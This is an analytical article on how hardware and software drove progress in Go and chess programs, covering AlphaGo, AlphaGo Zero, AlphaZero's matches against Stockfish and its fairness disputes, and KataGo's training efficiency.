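Grace estimates that Go programs improved by about one rank (one handicap stone) a year over three decades. Zen's rating on the Go server KGS rose at close to that rate between 2009 and 2013, and the Ing challenges show slightly slower progress in the 1990s.

The pace varied widely around this average. Programs advanced six stones in the Ing challenges between 1991 and 1997, but failed to win the next prize in the following three years. Against professionals, the handicap fell from nine stones to four between August 2008 and March 2012, or about 1.4 stones a year. It then stayed at four until 2015. In March 2015, Crazy Stone lost to the 9-dan professional Cho Chikun with a three-stone handicap.

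Grace thinks hardware could account for about half of the long-term progress. On KGS, one rank corresponds to 148 to 226 Elo points. If computing power doubled every year and each doubling added 100 points, hardware would add 44% to 68% of a rank a year. If computing power doubled every two years, hardware would add 22% to 34% of a rank a year.

### The regression across 104 programs

Thompson and colleagues compared the strength of 104 Go programs since 1990 with the computing power of their machines. Their data include AlphaGo and its successors as well as earlier programs. Ten times the compute was associated with 246 more rating points. Compute explained 49% of the variation in strength, compared with 88% in chess. Ratings typically differed from the fitted line by about 400 points in Go and 180 in chess.

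The fit is looser partly because Go programs changed methods twice in this period, first to MCTS and then to neural networks, so two programs with similar hardware could differ greatly in strength. Nearly all the chess programs in the study used alpha-beta search, and their methods improved more gradually as computers became faster.

The measurements were also poorer in Go. Thompson and colleagues often inferred a program's rank from the strength of its opponent and the number of handicap stones, so one lucky game could shift the result by several ranks. They measured compute for Go by the speed of the whole machine, which overstates the useful work of a large cluster. For chess they used positions searched per second, which already reflects some software improvements.

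The 246 points in Go are not comparable with the 242 in chess, because the Go figure comes from ranks converted to ratings on the European Go Federation's scale, where a rank is worth 100 points. Ten times the compute was therefore associated with about 2.5 ranks, which would be 360 to 560 Elo points by the KGS conversion. The experiments with MoGo and Pachi imply about 330 points for the same increase, and fewer at higher levels. Some of the gain that the regression attributes to compute probably came from better software, as in chess.

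Compute still has a clearer effect in Go than in chess when the researchers compare changes in strength with changes in compute. The estimate for Go falls only from 246 to 209 points (standard error 37), while the estimate for chess falls from 242 to 93. Go programmers often ran similar programs on machines of very different sizes within a few years, which may make the effect of hardware easier to detect.

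### How much compute MCTS saved

Comparisons between MCTS programs show modest software gains. In Dailey's tests, MoGo with 64 playouts a move was about as strong as FatMan with 1,024, which is 16 times as many. As with the pattern playouts, how much compute this saved depends on how long each program took per playout.

The gain over the older hand-written programs is much harder to estimate. It may have been small at GNU Go's level, since MoGo needed 70,000 fully random playouts per move to come close to an even score against GNU Go. That test was probably on the 9×9 board, where most of the early work was done.

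At higher levels the gain was much larger. Plaat writes that within a few years, MCTS programs reached 2 to 3 dan, 11 or 12 ranks above GNU Go. By the KGS conversion, this is a gap of about 1,630 to 1,850 Elo points. If GNU Go gained 100 points each time its compute doubled, it would need roughly 80,000 to 380,000 times as much to catch up. This estimate is too high to the extent that the newer programs ran on faster computers. It could also be too low, because it assumes that an alpha-beta program would gain as much from each doubling as an MCTS program, which is unlikely when searching one ply deeper can take 200 times the work. GNU Go might not have reached 3 dan with any practical amount of compute.

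## AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

Before 2015, the best Go programs scored a position by playing it out to the end with quick, weak moves. DeepMind kept their tree search but trained neural networks to suggest moves and score positions. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes the first version of AlphaGo, which beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015. Within two years DeepMind had a version about 2,000 Elo points stronger that ran on four chips, though training it took thousands of times as much compute.

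### What the networks replaced

AlphaGo's policy network, which gives each legal move a probability, had 13 layers and learned from 28 million positions in games between strong players on KGS. It predicted the human player's move up to 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier networks, and took about 3 milliseconds per position. AlphaGo also had a much simpler policy for playing games out quickly. This policy predicted only 24% of human moves but took 2 microseconds per move, so it could play about 1,500 games in the time the network took to play one.

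The value network estimates the result of a position without playing any moves, so it avoids the trade-off between the quality and speed of simulated games. In tests, one evaluation came close to the accuracy of playing 100 games from the position with a strong policy network, using 15,000 times less computation. This ratio is about what one would expect, since 100 games of 150 moves each require 15,000 network evaluations.

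The value network needed far more games than people had recorded. When DeepMind trained it on whole human games, it memorised the results, because consecutive positions differ by a single stone but share a winner. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. DeepMind therefore had a policy network play over 30 million games against itself and trained the value network on one position from each. This brought the error to 0.226 on the training games and 0.234 on new ones.

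The network that played these games was an improved copy of the first one. After a day of self-play training on 50 GPUs (graphics processors), it won more than 80% of its games against the original. Without any search, it won 85% of its games against Pachi, which ran 100,000 playouts a move. Yet AlphaGo's search worked better with the original, presumably because people consider a wider range of good moves.

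### One playout, step by step

At every position on the way down the tree, AlphaGo follows the move with the highest value of

*Q* + *cP*√*N* / (1 + *n*).

Here *Q* is the average result of earlier playouts through the move, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. *P* is the policy network's probability for the move, *n* is the number of visits to it, and *N* is the number of visits to all moves in the position. The constant *c* was 5 in the match against Fan Hui. Suppose AlphaGo has run 100 playouts from a position:

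| Move | *P* | Visits | *Q* | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 70 | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| B | 0.30 | 29 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| C | 0.02 | 1 | −0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| D | 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

AlphaGo follows move B and continues down the tree to a position at its edge. Suppose the value network scores this position at 0.4, but a quick game from there ends in a loss, which counts as −1. The 2015 version gave the two results equal weight, so the position scores −0.3. AlphaGo includes this score in the average for each move it followed. B now has 30 visits, an average of 0.135 and a total of 0.62, so the next playout also begins with B.

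The older UCT rule tries every legal move at least once, which takes hundreds of playouts on an empty Go board. AlphaGo may never try a move if its policy network gives that move a very low probability. This saves a lot of computation, but it makes the search slow to find a good move that the network has underrated.

### What each part was worth

Silver and colleagues tested AlphaGo with some of its parts switched off, on one machine with 48 CPUs and 8 GPUs. For the results in the right-hand column, a simpler policy based on hand-written features replaced the policy network.

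| How AlphaGo scored positions | Elo with the policy network | Elo without it |
|---|---|---|
| Value network and quick games | 2,890 | 2,077 |
| Quick games only | 2,416 | 1,457 |
| Value network only | 2,177 | 1,655 |

AlphaGo still relied on the quick games in 2015. Removing them lowered its rating by 713 points, compared with 474 for removing the value network. With neither network, AlphaGo was weaker than Crazy Stone, the best of the older programs, which had a rating of 1,929 on 32 CPUs. The full single-machine version won 494 of its 495 games against other programs.

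A larger version of AlphaGo, running on 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs, played Fan Hui. Its rating was 3,140, only 250 points above the single-machine version, although it used 22 times as many GPUs. This was a gain of about 56 points per doubling of GPUs. On a single machine, going from one GPU to two added 557 points, and going from four to eight added 40.

These ratings are linked to the human scale mainly through ten games against Fan Hui. AlphaGo won all five formal games and three of the five informal games, which were played at a faster pace. Winning eight games out of ten corresponds to a lead of 241 points, which matches the gap between AlphaGo's rating and Fan's rating of 2,908. If one game had gone the other way, that lead would have changed by roughly 100 points or more.

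### The hardware that played Lee Sedol

Reports disagree about the hardware AlphaGo used against Lee Sedol in March 2016. The Economist's *Showdown* (2016), published during the match, gives 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs, while Business Insider's *Here's how much computing power Google DeepMind needed to beat Lee Sedol* gives 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs. Both configurations appear in Silver and colleagues' account of the 2015 program. The version that played Fan Hui used the smaller one. The larger one was the biggest in a test of how strength grows with hardware, and it rated only 28 points higher than the smaller one.

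Two months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, Google (2016) announced that the program had run on its new TPUs, which let it think faster and look further ahead. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, October 2017) reported that it used 48 TPUs in place of GPUs, so the figure of 280 GPUs is wrong for that match. The program also needed CPUs for the search tree and the quick games, but DeepMind did not say how many.

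Thompson and colleagues added together AlphaGo's 1,920 CPUs, 280 GPUs and 48 TPUs to estimate that it had a 7,500-fold lead over Deep Blue. By the same method, the TPUs alone would give AlphaGo only 1.6 times as many processors as Deep Blue. Neither count reflects how much arithmetic each TPU can do.

### Four versions

DeepMind later compared its programs, giving each five seconds to think per move. The programs are named after their opponents, except for AlphaGo Master, which beat leading professionals online, and AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games.

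| Version | Playing hardware | Elo | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan, October 2015 | 1,202 CPUs, 176 GPUs | 3,144 | Beat Fan Hui 5–0 |
| AlphaGo Lee, March 2016 | 48 TPUs | 3,739 | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1 |
| AlphaGo Master, January 2017 | 4 TPUs | 4,858 | Beat top professionals 60–0 |
| AlphaGo Zero, October 2017 | 4 TPUs | 5,185 | Beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 |

AlphaGo Lee had larger networks than AlphaGo Fan, and its value network learned from games that AlphaGo played using search. AlphaGo Master used the same learning method and type of network as AlphaGo Zero, but its training started with human games, and it kept the hand-written input features and rollouts (fast simulated games).

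Under the Elo formula, the 4–1 result gives Lee Sedol a rating of about 3,500, which is 241 points below AlphaGo Lee. Shin Jinseo, a more recent champion, is rated 3,800, according to Thompson and colleagues. AlphaGo Zero is well over 1,000 points above either player, but the gap is uncertain because the top ratings are based on games between versions of AlphaGo. DeepMind included the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol in the calculation because ratings from self-play alone were unrealistically high.

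### How AlphaGo Zero trained itself

AlphaGo Zero has one network that gives both the move probabilities and the value of a position. Its only inputs are the current stone positions, those from the last few turns, and whose turn it is. The search uses almost the same selection formula as AlphaGo's, but it runs the network on every new position and plays no quick games.

Training began with random parameters. The program played games against itself, running 1,600 playouts before every move. For each position, it stored the share of visits that each move received and, once the game was over, the winner. Training then adjusted the network to reduce

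(*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π* log *p* + *c*‖*θ*‖².

The first term compares the predicted value *v* with the actual result *z*. The second is smallest when the network's probabilities *p* match the search's visit shares *π*. The third keeps the parameters *θ* small, so the network is less likely to memorise its training games.

Training the network to match the search's visit counts works because the search usually chooses better moves than the network would alone. Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 10%, but the playouts through it go well and it receives 640 of the 1,600 visits. The network is then trained towards a probability of 40% for that move. Because the trained network gives the move a higher probability from the start, the next search can use its playouts to explore what follows, which makes that search stronger and gives the network better targets to learn from.

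The results of finished games keep this loop tied to the rules of Go. To keep the games varied, DeepMind had the program choose its first 30 moves at random, in proportion to how often the search had visited each one, and add random noise to its move probabilities at the start of every search. The program resigned games that looked lost to save compute, but it played a tenth of its games to the end to check that it was not resigning too early.

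After every 1,000 training steps, the new network played 400 games against the best one so far. It replaced that network in generating self-play games only if it won more than 55% of the 400. The standard error of the win rate over 400 games between equal players is 2.5 percentage points, so a network that was no better would seldom pass.

In the first run, AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours. After three days it beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 under the conditions of the Lee Sedol match. DeepMind then trained a larger network for 40 days, which produced the version rated 5,185.

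AlphaGo Zero also benefited from a better network design. DeepMind trained four types of network on the same games and found that using a residual network, in which shortcuts carry information past some layers, raised the rating by more than 600 points over AlphaGo Lee's design. Combining the policy and value networks added about another 600. To compare self-play with human data, DeepMind also trained the new type of network on human games. This network predicted professional moves better than AlphaGo Zero's, 54% of the time against 49%, but AlphaGo Zero became the stronger player within a day.

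### The training bill

The size of the network and the number of games give an estimate of AlphaGo Zero's training compute. Nearly every layer applies 256 filters at each of the board's 361 points, and each filter has 3 × 3 × 256 weights. That comes to about 213 million multiplications and as many additions per layer. The larger network has 79 such layers, so evaluating one position takes about 33 billion FLOP.

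| | Three-day run | Forty-day run |
|---|---|---|
| Size of network | 20 blocks | 40 blocks |
| Self-play games | 4.9 million | 29 million |
| Playouts per move | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| FLOP per evaluation | 16 billion | 33 billion |
| FLOP for self-play | 2.5 × 10²² | 3.1 × 10²³ |

The totals assume one network evaluation per playout and 200 moves a game, the average of the five formal games against Fan Hui. Early resignations would lower the totals, as would the larger version's table of already evaluated positions.

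Almost all of this compute went into playing games. Updating the larger network's weights took 3.1 million batches of 2,048 positions. If learning from a position takes three times as much compute as evaluating it, these updates added about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 0.2% of the total. The games that tested new networks added about 4%.

The same method gives about 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for AlphaGo Fan, almost 4,000 times less than for the forty-day run. Its networks were smaller, at about 2.8 billion FLOP per evaluation. More importantly, its self-play games used no search, so each move took one evaluation instead of 1,600.

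AlphaGo Fan played on 176 GPUs and AlphaGo Zero on four TPUs, but they probably used a similar number of operations per move. A GPU took 4.8 milliseconds to run AlphaGo Fan's policy network, so 176 of them could run it at most 180,000 times in five seconds, using about 5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 playouts in 0.4 seconds during self-play. At that speed it would run 20,000 in five seconds, using about 7 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. By this estimate, AlphaGo Zero needed fewer chips mostly because each chip was faster, and it gained 2,000 Elo points by making better use of a similar number of operations.

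Training compute also grew relative to the compute used in play. Training AlphaGo Fan took about as much compute as choosing 160,000 moves at five seconds each. Training AlphaGo Zero took the equivalent of nearly 500 million moves, or several million games.

### How much search still contributed

DeepMind also tested AlphaGo Zero's network without search, always playing the move the network rated most probable. This version had a rating of 3,055, 89 points below AlphaGo Fan on 176 GPUs. It needed only one network evaluation per move, which takes 33 billion FLOP, about 15,000 times less than AlphaGo Fan could use. Most of this reduction in compute per move, at roughly professional strength, therefore came from better software, which required much more training.

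With search, the same network was rated 5,185, which is 2,130 points higher. By the Elo formula, the network without search would score about one point in 200,000 games against the version with search. Search had added less to the 2015 program, whose policy network was rated 1,517 alone and 2,890 as part of the full single-machine version. Search therefore did not become less useful as the networks improved. One likely reason is that a more accurate value network gives the search better evaluations of the positions it reaches.

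Reaching champion strength takes some search, but perhaps very little. Going from one evaluation to 20,000 takes about 14 doublings, so each would add 149 points if they all helped equally. At that rate, AlphaGo Zero would match AlphaGo Lee's rating of 3,739 with about 24 playouts a move. This estimate only interpolates between two measurements, and the first few doublings may add more or less than the later ones.

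The network's strength when playing without search also depended on search during training. It learned which moves to prefer from nearly six billion searches of 1,600 playouts each.

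## AlphaZero against Stockfish and the dispute over fair hardware

In December 2017, two months after AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind announced that the same method worked in chess. AlphaZero beat Stockfish 8 without losing any of their 100 games. It searched about 900 times fewer positions, but it ran on four TPUs, which Stockfish cannot use. Critics called the match unfair, and in 2018 DeepMind held a longer one under better conditions, which AlphaZero also won. Whether AlphaZero needed more or less compute than Stockfish depends on how one weighs a TPU against an ordinary processor.

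### From Go to chess

AlphaZero learns as AlphaGo Zero did, by training one network to predict the results of its own games and the moves its search selects. DeepMind removed the parts of the method that depended on Go. AlphaGo Zero estimated the probability of winning, but chess games can end in draws, so AlphaZero estimates the expected result, counting a loss as −1, a draw as 0 and a win as 1. AlphaGo Zero also used rotations and reflections, which don't change the value of a Go position, to get eight training positions from each one it reached. This doesn't work in chess because pawns move in only one direction, so AlphaZero didn't use it for any game, including Go.

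AlphaGo Zero used a new network for self-play only after that network had beaten the previous best in a test match. AlphaZero skipped the test and always used its latest network. It also ran 800 playouts a move during training instead of 1,600. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reports that AlphaZero won 61% of its Go games against a version of AlphaGo Zero. The more general method could therefore match the specialised one, although this took 13 days of training.

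Each layer of AlphaZero's network combines information from neighbouring squares. Chess seemed less suited to this type of network because a queen can cross the whole board in one move, but seven layers are enough to connect opposite corners, and AlphaZero's network has about 40. For each position, the network gives an expected result and a probability for each of 4,672 conceivable moves, and the program removes the illegal ones.

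Earlier chess programs based on MCTS had been much weaker than alpha-beta programs. Silver and colleagues suggest that MCTS suits a neural network because it averages the scores of many positions. Suppose a player can reach 100 equally good positions, and the network's scores for them are typically off by 0.1 in either direction. The highest score will be about 0.25 too high, and alpha-beta search would pass it up the tree. The average would be off by only about 0.01. AlphaZero's search visits promising lines more often than others, so its error lies somewhere between the two. Alpha-beta search can still be combined with a network, as Stockfish has done since 2020.

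### Nine hours on 5,000 TPUs

AlphaZero trained for chess in about nine hours. It used 5,000 first-generation TPUs to play 44 million games against itself and second-generation TPUs to update the network. DeepMind's 2017 preprint lists 64 second-generation TPUs, while the 2018 paper lists 16.

The total compute can be estimated from the size of the network. Chessprogramming wiki's *AlphaZero* describes 19 blocks of two layers, each with 256 filters, on a 64-square board. Evaluating one position takes about 3 billion FLOP, a fifth of what the smaller AlphaGo Zero network needed, mostly because a Go board has 361 points. AlphaZero ran its 800 playouts in 40 milliseconds, or 20,000 a second. If each of the 5,000 TPUs worked at that speed for nine hours, together they made 3.2 trillion evaluations, which took about 10²² FLOP.

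Two other figures support this estimate. The four TPUs used in the 2017 match evaluated 80,000 positions a second, which is also 20,000 each. 3.2 trillion evaluations over 44 million games would average 92 moves per game, or 46 by each player, which is a normal length for chess. Updating the network took 700,000 batches of 4,096 positions, which added less than 1% to the total.

AlphaZero's chess training run took about 40% as much compute as AlphaGo Zero's three-day run and about 3% as much as its forty-day run. In games played at one second a move, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, which used roughly 4 × 10²¹ FLOP.

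News reports emphasized the four hours of training. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original developers, called the figure "highly misleading" because of the amount of hardware involved, in a statement that Doggers printed in full in *AlphaZero Chess*. One TPU would have needed more than two years to do the same training, and about five years to do the full nine-hour run. The four TPUs that AlphaZero used in its matches would have taken 15 months to play all the training games.

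### The 2017 match and its critics

AlphaZero won 28 of the 100 games in the first match and drew 72, which corresponds to a rating lead of 100 points under the Elo formula. It won 25 games with White and only three with Black, which ChessBase called very unusual.

DeepMind also had the two programs play 100 games from each of 12 common openings. AlphaZero won all 12 matches, but in a few openings it lost more games than it won as Black. In one line of the Sicilian Defence, it won three games as Black, lost seven and drew 40.

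Stockfish's supporters objected to several of the conditions:

- **Memory.** Stockfish had 1 GB to store positions it had already searched. At about 11 bytes each, that is room for about 100 million positions. Stockfish searched 70 million a second, so it could have filled the memory in under two seconds and then had to overwrite earlier results for the rest of its minute.
- **Fixed time.** Each program had exactly one minute for every move. Stockfish's developers had put a lot of work into making it recognise critical positions and think longer about them, and a fixed time made this useless.
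- **Version and settings.** Stockfish 8 was a year old, and Romstad said that nobody had properly tested it with as many as 64 search threads.
- **Opening book.** Stockfish had to work out its opening moves during the game, although chess programs often use a prepared book.
- **Hardware.** The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura compared AlphaZero's hardware to a supercomputer and Stockfish's to his laptop.
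- **Evidence.** DeepMind published only ten games, all of them AlphaZero wins, and did not release the program. José Camacho Collados, an AI researcher and international chess master, wrote that scientific papers usually also show a system's weaknesses, according to The Register's *Checkmate* (2017).

Nakamura exaggerated the difference in hardware. DeepMind used the 5,000 TPUs only for training, and Stockfish's 64 threads were far more than a laptop of the time could run at once.

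Some of the other complaints could explain part of AlphaZero's lead but probably not all of it. In the forum thread *Reactions about AlphaZero from top GMs*, the contributor Laskos thought it silly to object to the time limit after a 28–0 result. Hippke's measurements support him, since halving Stockfish 8's search from 17.5 million positions a move lowered its rating by only 14 points. In the 2017 match it searched about 4.2 billion positions a move, and at that level extra search probably adds even less. Even at 14 rating points per doubling, making up 100 points would take about seven doublings, or about 140 times as much search. Better time management or more memory would not have increased the search that much, although a good opening book helps in ways other than adding search.

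Romstad expected many more draws under normal conditions, and he accepted that AlphaZero would also have improved with more work. He called the match "a comparison of apples to orangutans", and found it more interesting that two such different programs could both play at a superhuman level.

### The 2018 match

DeepMind based the conditions of the second match on those of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), which Stockfish had won in 2016. Stockfish used the same settings as in the 2016 final, including tables of exact results for endgames with up to six pieces.

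| | 2017 match | 2018 match |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 100 | 1,000 |
| Thinking time | 1 minute a move | 3 hours a game, plus 15 seconds a move |
| Stockfish's processors | 64 threads | 44 threads on 44 cores |
| Stockfish's memory for positions | 1 GB | 32 GB |
| AlphaZero's hardware | 4 TPUs | 4 TPUs and 44 CPU cores |
| Stockfish's positions per second | 70 million | 60 million |
| AlphaZero's positions per second | 80,000 | 60,000 |
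| AlphaZero's wins, draws and losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
| AlphaZero's lead by the Elo formula | 100 points | 52 points |

Both programs appear slower in 2018 partly because DeepMind measured their speeds differently. ChessBase explains that the 2017 figures came from the starting position and the 2018 figures were averages over whole games.

AlphaZero's 57.45% score in 2018 corresponds to a lead of 52 Elo points, not the 104 given by ChessBase, which describes the two results as roughly the same. The fall from 100 points in 2017 is too large to be due to chance. Allowing for random error, the lead was about 68 to 134 points in the 2017 match and 44 to 60 in the 2018 match. Draws rose from 72% of games to 84%, as Romstad had predicted. Longer thinking time usually increases the share of draws by itself, so the smaller lead does not show how much the original settings had hurt Stockfish.

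DeepMind answered other objections with extra matches. *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* (Pete, 2018) reports that AlphaZero did about as well against a development version of Stockfish from January 2018 as it had against Stockfish 8. It also beat a Stockfish variant with a strong opening book, although this variant won a substantial number of games when AlphaZero had Black. To avoid repeating games against this variant, AlphaZero chose some of its opening moves at random, which led to some losses. AlphaZero also won a match whose games started from the openings used in the 2016 TCEC final.

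This time DeepMind published 210 of the chess games, along with simplified code for the training and search methods. It still did not release AlphaZero itself, so nobody outside the company could repeat the match. AlphaZero had as many CPU cores as Stockfish plus four TPUs, so the hardware was still unequal.

### Matches with less time

DeepMind's best answer to the hardware complaint was to give AlphaZero less time than Stockfish. AlphaZero still won with a tenth of Stockfish's time, while searching about 1/10,000 as many positions. Stockfish came out ahead only when it had 30 times as long as AlphaZero.

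Cutting a program's thinking time to a tenth has about the same effect as cutting its hardware to a tenth, so AlphaZero would probably have matched Stockfish even if its own hardware had been 10 to 30 times slower. It lost its 52-point lead over three to five halvings of its time, or about 11 to 16 points per halving, close to the 14 points that Hippke measured for Stockfish 8. For unfair hardware to have decided the match, AlphaZero's machine would therefore need to have been equivalent to at least ten of Stockfish's.

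In DeepMind's 2017 tests, AlphaZero gained more than Stockfish from longer thinking time, so a ratio measured at three hours a game might not hold at one second a move.

### Why there is no neutral exchange rate

The 2018 paper justified the unequal hardware on the grounds that each program ran on the kind it was designed for. Stockfish cannot use TPUs, because its search consists of many short calculations and decisions. AlphaZero spends most of its time multiplying large matrices, which is nearly all TPUs are designed to do. The result of comparing the programs' compute depends on which quantity is held equal.

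Stockfish searched about 1,000 times as many positions a second as AlphaZero. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, told VentureBeat that AlphaZero was a thousand times more efficient than hand-written programs in "brute force calculation". That is true only if evaluating a position counts as the same amount of calculation in both programs.

At 60,000 positions a second and 3 billion FLOP each, AlphaZero's network used about 180 trillion FLOP a second. Stockfish's 44 cores ran at 2.2 GHz, which gave it about 1,600 clock cycles per position. If the cores executed one or two instructions per cycle, they executed 100 to 200 billion instructions a second in total, so AlphaZero did about 900 to 1,800 times as many operations as Stockfish. The two programs were about equally strong when AlphaZero had 10 to 30 times less thinking time, and even then it would have done roughly 30 to 180 times as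 many operations. The comparison is rough because a single instruction can perform several arithmetic operations.

Camacho Collados pointed out that TCEC at the time ran all its engines on the same processor. Each core in Stockfish's machine could do at most 32 floating-point operations per clock cycle, so all 44 could have run AlphaZero's network on about 1,000 positions a second, a sixtieth of its speed in the match. Stockfish was already ahead when AlphaZero had a thirtieth of the time, so Stockfish would probably have won on equal processors. Hippke's estimate that Leela Chess Zero needed about twice as much compute as Stockfish 8 on a Pentium supports this conclusion.

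Google did not sell its TPUs, so they had no market price. *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) compares the speed of one TPU to that of an Nvidia Titan V graphics card, but warns that the designs are not directly comparable. According to ChessBase, a newer card costing $1,200 was about as fast as the Titan V. Four of these, one for each of AlphaZero's TPUs, would have cost $4,800. AlphaZero's machine also had 44 CPU cores, so it would have cost ten times as much as Stockfish's only if Stockfish's two 22-core processors cost about $530 together, but server processors of that kind sold for thousands of dollars. At equal prices, Stockfish would have run on a faster machine, but probably not one fast enough to change the result.

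AlphaZero's machine used more power and had more chip area than Stockfish's, because it had TPUs as well as CPU cores. A tenfold difference is implausible, since each TPU would have had to use more than twice as much power as both of Stockfish's processors together, or be more than four times the size of one of them. If one counts only the TPUs, because AlphaZero's CPU cores did little of the work, AlphaZero could even have used less power or chip area than Stockfish. The chips' ages also affect the area comparison, since newer manufacturing methods fit more circuits into the same space.

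| Held equal | Change from the 2018 match | Likely winner |
|---|---|---|
| Positions searched | AlphaZero searches 1,000 times more | AlphaZero |
| Price, power or chip area | Stockfish gets a somewhat faster machine | AlphaZero |
| Type of processor | AlphaZero runs about 60 times slower | Stockfish |
| Operations | Stockfish does 900 to 1,800 times more | Stockfish |

The right measure depends on the question. A chess player choosing a computer cares about price, but finding out whether AlphaZero's method reduced the number of operations needed for strong play means counting operations. AlphaZero did not reduce that number. It used many more operations than Stockfish, though of a kind that specialised chips can perform efficiently. None of these comparisons includes the 10²² FLOP used to train AlphaZero, or the computer time that Stockfish's developers used for test games.

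### Tournaments with two kinds of hardware

Engine tournaments faced the same problem once neural-network programs entered. By December 2018, Leela was competing against Stockfish in Chess.com's Computer Chess Championship. If the organisers had run every program on CPUs, the neural networks would have been far too slow to compete. Giving them graphics cards meant choosing different hardware for each type of program, and that choice could decide who won.

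In the final of TCEC's sixteenth season, Stockfish beat the neural-network program AllieStein by 14 wins to 5, with 81 draws, according to *The TCEC16 Computer Chess Superfinal*. One of AllieStein's wins came when Stockfish crashed. The score corresponds to a lead of 31 Elo points. If AllieStein gained as much from extra speed as AlphaZero did, graphics hardware four to seven times faster would have evened the match.

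Followers of these tournaments use a figure called the Leela ratio to describe the balance of hardware. It is Leela's speed in positions per second divided by Stockfish's, multiplied by 875. The multiplier makes the ratio 1 for the 2017 match, in which AlphaZero searched 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish 70 million. A ratio of 0.5 means that Leela had half of AlphaZero's speed relative to Stockfish in that match. The ratio for the 2018 match is about 0.88.

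The ratio is useful only for comparing other matches with DeepMind's, and a value of 1 is not necessarily fair. It also depends on the software. The ratio halves if Leela's developers adopt a network that takes twice as long to run, even if the hardware stays the same and the new network makes the program stronger. It rises if Stockfish's developers adopt a slower evaluation function.

Testers can avoid the hardware question by limiting the number of positions each program may search, as Meloni (2021) did in more than 110,000 games with Stockfish and Leela. The results then do not depend on the computer's speed, so others can check them on their own machines. Such tests can measure how a program's strength grows with more search. When the two programs are compared with each other, however, an equal limit strongly favors the one that does more work per position. By the estimates above, AlphaZero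 did one to two million times as many operations per position as Stockfish.

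## Cheaper self-play training

DeepMind published the methods behind AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero but did not release the trained programs, so other developers had to train their own. Facebook trained its Go version, ELF OpenGo, on 2,000 GPUs. In 2019 the open-source program KataGo became slightly stronger than ELF OpenGo with about a fiftieth of the computation. KataGo's developers have since used their more efficient methods for much longer runs, and their total compute is now probably of the same order of magnitude as AlphaGo Zero's.

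### Copies of AlphaGo Zero

Facebook AI's *ELF OpenGo* reports that an early prototype of the program, playing on a single GPU, won all 20 of its games against four top-30 professionals, who had unlimited time to think. According to Facebook AI (2019), the final version learned from 20 million self-play games and beat the prototype 60% of the time, a lead of about 70 Elo points.

*Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020) describes how Leela Zero relied on volunteers, who donated GPU time over several years. Leela Chess Zero used the same approach. Its developers later started a new run, T60, with a bigger network that had to relearn the game. Lichess' *Learn with Leela!* put an early T60 version at only 1,700 to 1,800 on the site's rating scale.

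David Wu of the trading firm Jane Street wrote KataGo. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes a 19-day run on at most 28 GPUs. KataGo and ELF both trained on Nvidia's V100, so their GPU time is directly comparable.

| Run | GPUs | Days | GPU-years | Self-play games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELF OpenGo | 2,000 | 13–14 | 74 | 20 million |
| KataGo, June 2019 | 26–27 on average | 19 | 1.4 | 4.2 million |

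On one GPU, with 1,600 playouts per move for each side, KataGo won 239 of 400 games against ELF, a lead of 69 ± 36 Elo points. It also won two matches at equal thinking time, by 81 and 96 points.

Wu checked the saving by counting network evaluations instead of GPU time. Networks differ in size, so he weighted each evaluation by the number of blocks (groups of layers) times the square of the number of filters per layer. By this measure, too, KataGo needed about 50 times less computation than ELF.

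Training KataGo took about a tenth of the compute used for Leela Zero, but this comparison is much rougher. Wu rated the programs at equal numbers of playouts, which favors Leela Zero because its final network had 40 blocks and KataGo's had 20. Leela Zero also learned partly from games by ELF's networks, and Wu did not count the compute used for those games. On the other hand, bugs slowed the first 10% to 15% of Leela Zero's training.

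### Fifty times less than what?

ELF used more compute than AlphaGo Zero's three-day run, which had a network of the same size and the same 1,600 playouts a move but played only 4.9 million games, about a quarter of ELF's. KataGo used about 12 times less compute than that run, compared with 50 times less than ELF. That would put KataGo's training at around 2 × 10²¹ FLOP. Whether KataGo matched the three-day AlphaGo Zero in strength is unknown, because DeepMind never released the network.

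Even a 12-fold drop in compute in 20 months, from AlphaGo Zero to KataGo, is fast, since it means halving about every six months. OpenAI's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, fell by a factor of 44 in seven years, halving every 16 months. But the Go rate comes from two programs in the first years of a new method, when easy improvements are most likely to remain.

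KataGo reached champion strength well before the end of its run. Wu gives rough human equivalents for its networks, each searching 1,600 playouts a move:

| Day | Network | Elo relative to ELF | Rough strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 blocks | −1,276 | Strong or top amateur |
| 1.75 | 10 blocks | −850 | Strong professional |
| 7.5 | 15 blocks | −329 | Superhuman |
| 19 | 20 blocks | +76 | Superhuman |

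KataGo therefore passed the best human player between day 1.75 and day 7.5, after roughly 35 to 190 of the run's approximately 500 GPU-days. Most of the training came after that point and made KataGo stronger still.

By the end of the second day, KataGo had used the equivalent of 2.5 billion evaluations of its largest network, or about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. It then played at about the level of the AlphaGo version that beat Fan Hui, with half the estimated compute. So by 2019, reaching professional strength in Go from scratch took no more compute than DeepMind had needed in 2015 when starting from millions of human positions.

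### Where KataGo's savings came from

Wu measured each technique's effect by removing it and training again for about two days. The factors below show how much longer training took to reach the same strength without that technique.

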